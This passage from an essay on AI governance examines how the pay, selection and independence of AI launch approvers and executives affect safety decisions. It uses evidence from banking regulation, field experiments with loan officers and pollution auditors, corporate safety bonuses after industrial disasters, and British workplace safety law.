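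Other proposals are meant to improve on cash. One is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then give them a huge prize. Only people with other income could afford to take such a job, and someone who works unpaid may well be getting their reward from somebody else. Another is a stock that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly benefits the world, though someone would have to decide when that had happened.

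According to a proposal from the Cato Institute, bank examiners tend not to intervene. The proposal would give them "phantom" securities, whose payout follows the market price of the bank's debt and shares, with most of the weight on debt. Lenders gain little when a bank has a good year but lose heavily when it fails, so an examiner paid like a lender has reason to step in early. An AI approver paid this way would care much less about a 5% fall in the share price. They would still have no financial reason to worry about harm that left the company able to repay its debts.

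### The rule for banks

Banks faced the same problem after the financial crisis that began in 2007. In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities that soon afterwards became the Financial Stability Board, published its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. Under the third principle, staff who control risk must have appropriate authority, and their pay must be independent of the business areas they oversee and reflect their importance to the firm.

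A bank uses its risk staff's measurements to work out how much profit the traders have really made, and so how large the traders' bonuses should be. If short-term profit also feeds into the risk staff's own pay, they have a reason to measure in the traders' favour. The principles therefore keep front-line staff from influencing risk staff's pay. They also warn against paying risk staff too little, because good people won't take the job and colleagues won't respect those who do.

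EU banking law now contains a similar rule. A bank must pay staff in its control functions according to how well they meet their own function's objectives, regardless of how the business they control performs. A related EU regulation lists risk management, compliance and internal audit as the typical control functions. The board's pay committee, or the full board if there is no such committee, directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. EU guidance is stricter for board members who supervise a bank's management. They should receive only fixed pay, except in unusual cases.

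Fernhill would fail this test because its chief product officer writes the risk reviewer's annual rating. A board committee could write that rating instead, at almost no expense.

The rule doesn't settle the argument about stock, however, because it separates a risk officer's pay from the performance of the trading desk the officer checks, but not from the whole bank's performance. The 2009 principles tie the total bonus pool to the firm's overall performance and let the mix of cash and shares vary with a person's role. In a bank with dozens of businesses, one desk's profits barely affect the value of a risk officer's shares. But an AI developer may depend on a single family of models, in which case the business under review is nearly the whole company. If such a developer copied the banks' rule word for word, its evaluators would still hold stock whose value depends on the releases they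 judge.

The Forum also doubted that banks would change by themselves. Banks hire from the same pool of people, so one that reforms first risks losing staff to one that hasn't. An AI company that switched its evaluators' pay from shares to cash while its rivals' shares were rising fast would face the same risk.

### What loan officers do when their pay changes

A loan officer's job is fairly close to a risk reviewer's, and researchers can check the officer's decisions against what borrowers later did. Cole and colleagues had 206 loan officers from Indian banks make 14,369 decisions on real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers saw only what the lender had known at the time. Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who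 had defaulted, and one that the lender had turned down.

The mildest scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that went bad, and 10 rupees for declining. Someone who cared only about money would have approved any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. The researchers compared it with two others:

- **Pay for volume** rewarded every approval. It raised the approval rate by about eight percentage points, from 71%, and cut the profit on each loan by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan.
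- **Pay with a penalty** gave a larger reward for good loans and took money away for bad ones. Officers became 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that went on to default, while total approvals fell by less than four points. Profit rose by $149 to $176 per loan, on a typical loan of about $6,400.

The penalty made officers more discerning as well as more reluctant. They also worked harder. When they had to pay 3 rupees to open each further section of a file, they opened about one more section than officers on the mild scheme, who averaged roughly four.

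Officers paid by volume still turned down about a fifth of the applications, although every refusal cost them money. Professional pride or concern for their careers evidently influenced their decisions, which is why the earlier table includes a conscience column.

The officers also rated the riskiness of each loan. The researchers didn't pay them for these ratings and told them that nobody would review the ratings. Volume pay still made the ratings more favourable, by about 0.16 standard deviations in the main results. The officers may have looked less carefully and found fewer warning signs, or wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or believed what suited them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In each case, a bank that used its officers' ratings to check whether volume pay was doing damage would see loans rated safer than before. An AI company would have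 the same problem if it judged its launch incentives by its reviewers' risk scores.

The incentives were weaker in sessions where officers were paid 90 days later. Officers on the penalty scheme bought 1.2 more sections of each file than the comparison group when payment was immediate, but about 0.5 fewer when it was delayed. Delay also appeared to reduce the damage from volume pay, since loans made under that scheme became more profitable. Deferral seems to have made officers care less about the bonus in general, so it reduces the behaviour the bonus encourages, whether good or bad. This is compatible with Inderst's theoretical model, in which compulsory deferral can either improve or worsen loan quality.

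Even so, immediate payment isn't realistic for most approvers. The researchers could pay for results on the same day only because they already knew the results. A company that wants to penalise harm has to wait until the harm appears, and should expect the promised penalty to influence approvers less with each month of delay.

The same experiment included something close to a clawback. Officers received 200 rupees at the start of a session and could lose it through bad approvals. They seemed to work a little harder and approve slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. This result doesn't support clawbacks, but it is only weak evidence against them because the stakes were tiny and nobody could lose a job.

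Officers at the 75th percentile of effort opened about 45% more of each file than those at the 25th percentile, a larger difference than any of the pay schemes produced. Officers' personalities had little effect on how they responded to pay. A company therefore seems able to gain separately from choosing conscientious approvers and from paying them sensibly.

### Deadlines, cut-offs and status

The American bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied ran its experiment on working loan officers, who also had to find customers. They were more like Fernhill's product manager, if the product manager could approve launches, than like its reviewer. An earlier version of the study, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), reports that officers on volume pay gained influence over which loans the bank approved, but their recommendations contained no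 more information than before. Loans made at the end of the month were also more likely to perform poorly. A launch bonus that expires on 30 September encourages the same rush to approve before a deadline.

One response is to remove discretion and approve whatever passes a fixed test. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines a case where loan approval depended only on recorded data and a cut-off score, but officers were still paid more for higher loan volume. Officers increasingly re-entered applications until they cleared the cut-off, and the loans that had needed extra attempts were more likely to default.

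An AI evaluation with a pass mark has the same weakness. Suppose an unsafe version of Fernhill's agent has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on each run, because its answers vary. If the team can run the test five times and report the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Release criteria written in advance need a rule about repeat attempts, and the record should show how many times the team ran the test.

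The level of a risk officer's pay may matter as well as its form. In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied American subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. Lenders at the time could sell these loans to investors, so they had less reason to check them. Stronger risk departments partly made up for this. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, explain that the study measured a department's strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Lenders where that share was higher had lower default rates.

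This is only a correlation. A cautious lender might both pay its risk manager well and avoid bad loans, and raising the salary at a reckless one might achieve nothing. The same problem applies to Ellul and Yerramilli's study of 72 American bank groups, which found that strong risk management went with fewer extreme losses, though their further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole pattern. The practical lesson is to replace an evaluator's stock with cash of similar value, because an evaluator who has no stock and earns a third of what the engineers earn has one less conflict of interest but may have trouble getting anyone to listen.

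### When the polluter stops paying the auditor

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, and what they were paid for. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The formal safeguards included a limit of three years in a row with the same factory and the threat that a dishonest auditor would lose its licence. Yet factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of measuring the pollution, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

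Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative. All 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits took part, and half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
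- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of them were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest.

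Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. At least some of the bias in Gujarat disappeared once auditors were rewarded for accuracy, perhaps because much of it had been deliberate. This partly answers the objection that conflicts of interest work below awareness and so are hard to correct with incentives.

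The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. A company that copied only the flat fee would have no evidence from the trial that the fee works on its own.

### Approving AI when nobody counts the defaults

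In the Indian data, more than 90% of defaults came within a loan's first five months. An AI approver makes far fewer decisions than a loan officer, and any harm may be rare, slow to appear or impossible to trace.

This makes pay for outcomes unreliable even when a company is serious about it. Suppose an approver signs off ten launches a year, and the company holds back a bonus for three years and cancels it if there is a serious incident. A careful approver accepts a 2% chance of an incident per launch, and a careless one accepts 4%. Over 30 launches, about 45% of careful approvers would lose their bonus (1 − 0.98³⁰) and about 29% of careless ones would keep it (0.96³⁰). Clawback makes more sense for conduct that someone can establish afterwards, such as hiding a failed test, than for bad luck.

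Gujarat is a better model because its auditors earned money for accurate reports, whether or not the factories were clean. At Fernhill, the finance department could pay for safety reviews out of a central budget and assign reviewers to launches at random. An outside team could rerun a fifth of the tests without notice, and the reviewers' bonus could depend on how closely their results matched the outside team's, regardless of whether they approved the launch.

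AI testing differs from pollution monitoring in Gujarat in one important way. Gujarat had legal limits for known pollutants, and a second reading could show that the first was false. Repeating an AI test can show that a reviewer misreported the result or stopped at a lucky run, but not that the test missed a danger. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so repeating its tests perfectly would have led to the same mistake. Paying reviewers only for results that others can reproduce might also discourage them from mentioning a vague unease, which was the only warning OpenAI had. A fixed salary is safer for the part of the job that involves raising such concerns.

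American lawmakers are considering who should choose and pay outside checkers of AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers under these schemes, which is how Gujarat's audits worked before the trial. The article would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. However, insurers pay only for harm that leads to a successful claim, so they would overlook some of the same harms that shareholders do. Randomly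 assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund would change the schemes less, and researchers have tested this approach elsewhere.

The public evidence on how AI companies pay safety staff still consists largely of job advertisements. These can show that a role comes with stock, but not whether the person in it has a launch target or who rates their performance. The 2009 banking principles require firms to publish enough about pay for outsiders to judge whether it encourages reckless risks. An AI company could do the same without revealing anyone's salary by publishing what share of its approvers' pay is in stock, whether any of it depends on a launch, who decides their raises, and what would make the company take back a bonus.

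## Safety targets in executives' bonuses

Flat salaries and centrally paid fees suit reviewers, but a company may want to keep sales bonuses for the executives who run its products. It can add a safety bonus alongside them. In the multitask model, safety work suffered because nobody could measure it, so a safety bonus depends on finding a measure that rises and falls with actual safety.

A company can tie an executive's bonus to safety in several ways. With a weighted score, safety is one of several measures that determine the bonus. With a gate, the executive gets no bonus unless they meet a safety condition, even if sales are strong. With a deduction, the company cuts the bonus after harm is discovered, much as it would with clawback.

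### How revenue outbids safety

Suppose Fernhill's chief product officer has a target bonus of £100,000, and the sales part of it is proportional to sales. If Fernhill delays the launch to repair the leak, the agent will bring in its target of £12 million in sales. A bank offers a contract worth a further £4 million if the agent goes live by 30 September with access to order histories. Taking that contract means failing the safety measure.

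| Bonus plan | Wait and repair the leak | Launch on time |
|---|---|---|
| Sales only | £100,000 | £133,000 |
| Weighted score, 20% on safety | £100,000 | £107,000 |
| Weighted score, 40% on safety | £100,000 | £80,000 |
| Gate | £100,000 | £0 |
| Sales only, but half deducted if the leak comes to light (30% chance) | £100,000 | £113,000 on average |

With a 20% weight on safety, the officer loses £20,000 by failing on safety and gains about £27,000 from the bank's contract. More generally, let *w* be the weight on safety and *g* the proportion by which an unsafe launch raises sales. The officer earns more by launching whenever (1 − *w*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, so the weight must be at least *g*/(1 + *g*) to remove that gain. Here *g* is one-third, so the weight must be at least 25%. If the launch would double sales, the weight must be at least 50%.

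The same threshold applies to the expected deduction, which is the share of the bonus deducted multiplied by the chance that anyone discovers the harm. If the officer would lose half the bonus and the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected deduction is 15%, which is too little. A cheaper remedy is to cap the sales part of the bonus at its target. The bank's contract would then add nothing to the officer's bonus, and a 20% weight would be enough.

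With a gate, extra sales can't make up for missing the safety condition, but whoever decides whether the executive has met it comes under great pressure. At Fernhill that might be the risk reviewer, whose annual rating the chief product officer writes. A gate also stops working once an executive has failed it, because someone who misses the condition in February, for example, has no bonus left to protect for the rest of the year.

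These calculations assume that the executive cares only about money. A small weight on safety might still influence an executive who sees it as a sign that the board values safety, but the same executive could infer from the larger weight on sales that the board values sales more.

### Transocean's best year

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance".

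Transocean (2011) explained how it calculated executives' cash bonuses in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies. Safety had a weight of 25%, cash flow 50%, a new computer system 15% and the construction of new rigs 10%. Half of the safety part depended on the number of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. The other half depended on a severity score, which gave each incident between 1 and 30 points according to how badly it could have hurt someone.

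The injury rate was 0.74, above the target of 0.73, and the severity score was 35.4, below the limit of 38.0. Together, these results produced a safety payout of 115% of the target amount.

A disaster could have so little effect because the injury rate counts a death as one case, the same as a wound that needs more than minor first aid. The severity scale's maximum is 30 points, for an incident that could kill, so one that kills many people or destroys a rig scores no higher. Transocean had about 120 other rigs, and an ordinary year on those could outweigh a catastrophe on one. The managers responsible for a rig also rated the severity of its incidents, although the company reviewed their ratings.

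At the chief executive's suggestion, the board's pay committee then used its discretion to cancel the injury half and keep the severity half, so executives received 67.4% of their target for safety and 44.8% of their target bonus overall. The same committee had cancelled the whole safety part for 2008 because of deaths that year, and the entire bonus for 2009, so executives earned more for safety in the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster than in either of the two years before it.

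Cash flow fell far short of its target and paid nothing, so it reduced the 2010 bonus more than safety did. The computer system contributed about 28 of the 44.8 percentage points, and safety contributed about 17.

Transocean's chief executive, Steven Newman, received a bonus of $374,062 in a package worth $5.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). Under the company's formula, about $141,000 of the bonus was for safety. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after widespread press coverage, senior executives announced they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

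Transocean's bonus plan measured the everyday dangers of working on a rig. Those may well have decreased in 2010, and nothing suggests that the company miscalculated.

### What BP counted before Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

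*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can blow up a plant. Handrails and protective boots reduce everyday injuries but don't prevent a corroded pipe from failing.

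BP managers' bonuses depended mainly on yearly performance contracts, which had no targets for process safety. Through 2005, the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans were the injury rate and the rate of injuries that kept people off work. BP had also challenged its refineries to cut their budgets by 25%, and at least one senior manager told the panel that progress towards this became a milestone in every plant manager's contract. Maintenance spending at Texas City had already fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999.

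BP rewarded executives for lower injury rates, and the rates did improve. The company took the improvement as evidence that its refineries were under control, which the panel called a false sense of confidence. In that respect, the injury targets may have been worse than no safety target, because executives without reassuring figures might have asked about the condition of the pipes.

The panel's terms barred it from assigning blame for the explosion, and it could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work. Its report is therefore strong evidence of what the bonuses left out, but not of whether they caused the explosion.

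BP also appears to have cut bonuses after the explosion. The chief executive's bonus for 2005 was 40% lower than the year before, although BP had its best financial results ever, and the panel inferred that the explosion was part of the reason. Senior executives' bonuses in the refining and marketing division averaged 13% less than those of their peers in other divisions. BP dismissed three hourly workers and three junior supervisors. The panel could not conclude from this that BP had truly held accountable the managers ranked between the junior supervisors and the senior executives, who had made many of the decisions about maintenance.

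### When fewer reports pay better

An executive's injury figures can improve because fewer workers are hurt or because fewer injuries are reported. Under Transocean's 2010 plan, an injury rate 10% better than the target raised the payout on that measure from 100% to 150%. Newman's target bonus was $900,000 and the injury measure made up an eighth of it, so the improvement would have been worth $56,250 to him. He would have received the same amount if the injuries had happened but gone unreported. Injuries can go unreported even if no executive orders a cover-up, because supervisors can work out which news their superiors would rather not receive.

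Baker and colleagues concluded that BP's systems probably led to under-reporting. Many workers, particularly at three of the five refineries, believed that some incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) went unreported. Some workers feared blame or retaliation, and others expected nobody to act on a report. BP ran a confidential hotline, but most of the hourly workers interviewed had never heard of it. It received only two concerns about process safety from the five refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006.

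The panel didn't test whether bonuses contributed to the underreporting, and fear of blame alone could explain it. But its findings make reported injuries a poor basis for anyone's pay. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, asked BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and find new indicators of safety.

AI incidents are easier to miss than physical injuries such as broken arms. When Fernhill's agent shows one customer another's order, the customer who sees it may ignore it, and the customer whose order it was never finds out. The product team also controls the logs that would reveal the leak, so a bonus for few reported leaks would reward the team for not searching the logs.

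### A small weight at Microsoft, a large one at Boeing

Microsoft described a more recent attempt in its 2025 proxy statement, the document a listed company sends to shareholders before their annual vote. The company made security a separate category in senior executives' bonuses for the financial year that began in July 2024. In the cash bonus of the chief executive, Satya Nadella, security had a 10% weight, revenue and operating income together had 70%, and products, customers and company culture had the remaining 20%.

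Nadella's target cash bonus was $7.5 million. The directors scored his security work at 140% of target, which earned him $1.05 million. Windows Central reported that his total pay was $96.5 million, about $84 million of it in stock. A security score of zero would have reduced that total by only about 1%.

The stock award depended on revenue growth, with an adjustment for how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. Revenue from Xbox games and services had a 15% weight in the award. Stock made up 83% of Nadella's target pay, which implies a target award of roughly $50 million. Xbox revenue was therefore worth about $7 million to him at target, compared with $750,000 for security.

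The directors' reasons for the high score included the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, help for more than 700 rural hospitals, and measurable progress in areas such as detecting threats. They published no formula connecting any of this to 140%. Most of the items describe effort, and shareholders can't tell from them whether attackers now succeed less often.

Nadella's pay fell by about 6% the following year, to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that weaker Xbox revenue helped reduce his cash bonus.

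Microsoft's security category covers cybersecurity, not whether its AI models behave safely. The directors did credit Nadella with promoting responsible AI, but as one of several items under culture. There is little public evidence that any AI company pays executives specifically for the safety of its models. Some private developers may do so without disclosing it, since they don't have to publish their executives' pay.

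Boeing gave safety far more weight in 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Safety and quality became 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division, where financial results had previously made up 75%. By the rule above, an unsafe decision would have to raise revenue by 150% to offset a weight of 60%. A weight that large makes the choice of measure more important, because managers will work hard to improve whatever number it applies to.

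### Why a clean record proves little

Boards may be tempted to solve the measurement problem by paying for the result they want, a year without a disaster. Suppose a careful company has a 1 in 200 chance of disaster at each launch and a careless one has a 1 in 50 chance. Their chances of completing 20 launches without a disaster are:

Careful: (1 − 1/200)²⁰ = 90%

Careless: (1 − 1/50)²⁰ = 67%

The careless company is four times as dangerous as the careful one, yet it has a 67% chance of completing 20 clean launches, compared with 90% for the careful company. If a company's directors start out thinking it is equally likely to be careful or careless, 20 clean launches should raise their confidence that it is careful from 50% to only 58% (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.67), calculated from unrounded figures). They would need 194 clean launches in a row to be 95% confident, which would take more than 19 years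 at ten launches a year. Even a careful company would have only a 38% chance of achieving that.

A disaster is more informative, but it comes too late to prevent anything. After one, the directors' confidence that the company is careless would rise to 78%, so cancelling the bonus would still punish a careful team about one time in five.

The rarity of disasters also weakens the incentive to prevent them. If Fernhill paid an executive £20,000 for getting through a launch without a disaster, reducing the risk from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 would improve the chance of collecting that money by 1.5 percentage points. That improvement is worth £300, and few executives would delay a launch by three weeks for that amount.

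Counting smaller, more frequent incidents gives a board more data, but it can repeat BP's mistake. Fernhill's agent might wrongly promise a refund several times a day, while an attacker might trick it into handing over thousands of order histories once in ten years. Stricter refund rules would reduce the daily count but wouldn't stop the attacker. The four leaks in testing would be more useful to count, because whatever let the agent show one customer another's order might also let an attacker collect many orders.

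### Paying for precautions

Injury rates and disaster-free years are lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators track the precautions meant to prevent it, such as inspections carried out on schedule. After Texas City, BP began monitoring both kinds for process safety and putting better measures into refinery managers' contracts.

Leading indicators have a statistical advantage because precautions happen far more often than disasters. Suppose a careful company repairs 95% of serious faults by their deadline, a careless one repairs 80%, and each has 60 to repair in a year. If the board pays the bonus only when no more than six repairs are late, the careful company's executives earn it 97% of the time and the careless company's 3%. One year of repairs distinguishes the two companies better than 20 launches did. But the rule measures only late repairs,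 so the board has to assume that companies with more of them have a higher risk of disaster.

The indicators in this table would suit a company that releases AI systems. Executives could game every one of them.

| Leading indicator | How to game it | A version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations finished before launch | Drop the difficult tests, or call the launch a "limited preview" | An outside team chooses the tests, and any use by customers counts as a launch |
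| Serious faults repaired on time | Relabel faults as minor, or close them without a repair | Someone outside the product team rates the faults and retests a random sample |
| Near misses reported | File trivial reports to reach a target | Reward prompt investigation, not the number of reports |
| Time taken to switch the system off in a drill | Warn the operations team beforehand | Unannounced drills at busy times |
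| Staff who have completed safety training | Click through the slides | Test staff on an unfamiliar case some months later |

Fernhill's September launch shows how much the choice of indicator matters. The evaluation lead had run all 2,000 simulated conversations before the launch date, so under a bonus for finishing evaluations, the chief product officer would have received the full amount despite the bad results. A bonus for repairing serious faults before launch would have given the officer a reason to wait, because nobody had yet found the cause of the four leaks.

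The obvious way to get round that measure is to relabel faults. The careless company in the calculation would typically repair 12 of its 60 faults late. If its managers reclassified six of those 12 as minor, they would meet the limit and earn the bonus without repairing anything sooner.

Some precautions are also so easy to complete that targets for them don't distinguish good managers from bad. If everyone meets such a target in full every year, the bonus for it is in effect part of their salary. Transocean's targets for its new computer system covered staff training, the launch date and the share of time the system was running. The company earned the top payment on all three, exactly meeting the thresholds of 98% for training and 99.5% for running time. That may reflect good management, or thresholds that were too low.

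Leading indicators also cover only dangers that somebody has thought to measure, and OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy before its GPT-4o update. Counting the written objections that managers had answered before launch might have revealed the expert testers' unease. But an executive whose bonus depended on that count would have a reason to discourage people from writing down their objections. The board would do better to read the objections itself and not base bonuses on them.

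## Workplace health and safety as a model

A company that adds a safety measure to an executive's bonus decides for itself how much safety is worth. British employers have less freedom over the physical dangers of their work. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to protect the health, safety and welfare of its staff and to avoid endangering anyone else its business affects.

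The Act also covers anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies equipment for use at work. They must test it, tell buyers which uses it was designed or tested for, and pass on new information if a serious risk becomes known. A supplier can rely on someone else's tests only where that is reasonable. Under rules like these, Fernhill and a hospital that buys its agent would both be accountable for checking the agent.

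Parliament wrote the Act with machinery and chemicals in mind, and it is unclear whether software on its own would count as equipment. A leak of customers' order histories would usually fall outside the Act because it injures nobody. The Act is still a useful model because, when there is doubt about a precaution, the company has to justify leaving it out. At Fernhill's launch meeting, the risk reviewer instead had to persuade the chief product officer that the leaks mattered more than the sales.

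That rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Under the judgment, which the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it. The owner can refuse a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, points out that the case was an injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates the Act. HSE still relies on the judgment.

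### What a precaution can cost

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a calculation. The employer divides the cost of a precaution by the value of the harm it prevents, and can leave the precaution out if the result is above a "disproportion factor". There is no formula for the factor, but HSE describes rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors use: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public.

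Suppose a group of hospitals uses a version of Fernhill's agent to answer 500,000 messages a year from patients. Tests suggest that it will fail to pass about 100 urgent messages to a nurse. Doctors expect these failures to cause 0.1 deaths, 0.5 permanently disabling injuries and 5 serious but temporary injuries a year. Using the values in HSE's checklist, which date from 2003, the yearly harm comes to

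0.1 × £1,336,800 + 0.5 × £207,200 + 5 × £20,500 = £339,780

The hospitals consider three precautions, each in addition to the one above it.

| Precaution | Extra cost a year | Share of the original harm prevented | Value of that harm | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter sends messages that mention certain symptoms to a nurse | £150,000 | 60% | £204,000 | 0.7 |
| A nurse also reads every other message about health | £400,000 | 30% | £102,000 | 3.9 |
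| Staff answer all messages without the agent | £3,000,000 | 10% | £34,000 | 88 |

The filter is worth its cost by any measure. Giving up the agent would be grossly disproportionate, even if staff then never missed an urgent message. The test matters most for the nurse, because a precaution that costs almost four times what it saves would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the test, the hospitals must pay for the nurse if the disproportion factor is 10, but not if it is 2.

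An operations director with a cost-cutting target would naturally argue for a factor of 2. But HSE expects the employer to justify a low factor, and warns that some estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the agent misses three times as many urgent messages as the tests suggest, the ratio for the nurse falls to 1.3, and the hospitals must pay even under a factor of 2. The hospitals would have trouble defending a refusal on these figures alone.

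The rules also limit what a company can count as a cost. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), guidance from the rail regulator, says a company's ability to afford a precaution is irrelevant. Under HSE's checklist, a company can count production it loses during a delay, but can't treat postponed production as if it were all lost. By this reasoning, Fernhill could count sales it lost outright because of a three-week delay, but not the product manager's missed bonus, because the company would keep that money.

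One software repair can reach every customer. If a £400,000 improvement to the agent prevented as much harm at each of ten hospital groups as the nurse does at one, its ratio would be only 0.4. The test therefore requires a company to spend more on safety as it sells a system more widely.

The test works less well for rare disasters. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, eliminating it for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. Even if the company must spend up to 10 times that value, the limit is only about £93,000. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be about £9.3 million. Engineers can estimate such chances from the failure records of pumps and valves. A new AI model has no comparable record, so whoever chooses the probability largely determines the spending limit.

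HSE therefore doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own, and a company can't use one to avoid established good practice. AI has much less established practice to follow. Copying competitors may not be enough, because ORR distinguishes good practice from what an industry generally does. Even on the railways, which have long accident records, a 2025 ORR review found that companies tested reasonable practicability inconsistently.

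### Giving workers a say

A duty is easier to ignore if the people in danger can't see what the employer is doing. *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* let any trade union that an employer recognises appoint safety representatives from among the staff. They should normally have two years' experience of the employer or of similar work. The employer must give them:

- access to inspect the workplace every three months, or sooner if conditions change substantially, with a chance to talk to staff in private;
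- copies of the records that safety law requires the employer to keep, apart from health records that identify someone;
- other information they need, unless releasing it would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to safety, or another exception applies, such as national security;
- paid time for the work and for reasonable training, which they can enforce at a tribunal;
- consultation "in good time" on matters such as the health and safety effects of new technologies.

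If two representatives ask in writing, the employer must set up a safety committee within three months to keep safety measures under review. Neither the committee nor the representatives can veto the employer's plans, although separate laws protect some workers who stop dangerous work. HSE explains that employees without union representation have a right to be consulted under separate regulations, either directly or through representatives they elect.

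The employer pays a safety representative, but only the union can withdraw the appointment. An employer could still try to sack a troublesome representative, but employment law forbids victimising representatives for doing their job. Fernhill's risk reviewer has more technical knowledge and a better view of the launch than a safety representative would, but less independence.

It is harder to say how many injuries these arrangements prevent. In 2000 the British government's safety strategy stated that workplaces with union representatives and joint committees had over 50% fewer injuries than those with no consultation. A gap of almost that size could appear even if committees did nothing. Imagine 100 careful firms with two injuries a year each and 100 careless firms with six. If 80 of the careful firms have a committee but only 20 of the careless ones do, the averages are:

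With a committee: (80 × 2 + 20 × 6) ÷ 100 = 2.8 injuries

Without a committee: (20 × 2 + 80 × 6) ÷ 100 = 5.2 injuries

Firms with committees have 46% fewer injuries purely because careful firms are more likely to have one. This comparison can also hide a real benefit, because workers at dangerous plants have more reason to demand a committee, and active representatives may get more injuries reported.

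WorkSafe New Zealand's *Worker engagement, participation and representation literature review* could not quantify the effect of worker participation and advised the country's regulator not to claim a figure. But it found long-standing qualitative and circumstantial evidence in favour of participation, particularly where workers have real influence. UBC's *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review*, which covered 31 studies, reports that specialists similarly believe a committee is necessary but not sufficient. An AI company that set up a committee without giving its members the access and paid time would be copying the part of the model with the weakest case for working by itself.

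### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to the energy secretary's summary to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Cullen traced the disaster to poor communication and weak management control, and thought senior managers had been "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained".

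Occidental's permit-to-work system, which is meant to stop one crew from starting equipment that another has taken apart, had already failed in an earlier fatal accident, and a court had fined the company. According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Cullen told a conference in 2018 that managers had rejected seabed isolation valves and structural fireproofing as impractical. They had no doubt about what an explosion would do, but had not accepted that one would happen. They were judging what was reasonably practicable, and nobody outside the company had to agree with them before the platform operated.

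Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, but Cullen thought the inspection system did not focus enough on how Occidental managed safety. The opposition's spokesman said only eight full-time field inspectors covered 217 installations.

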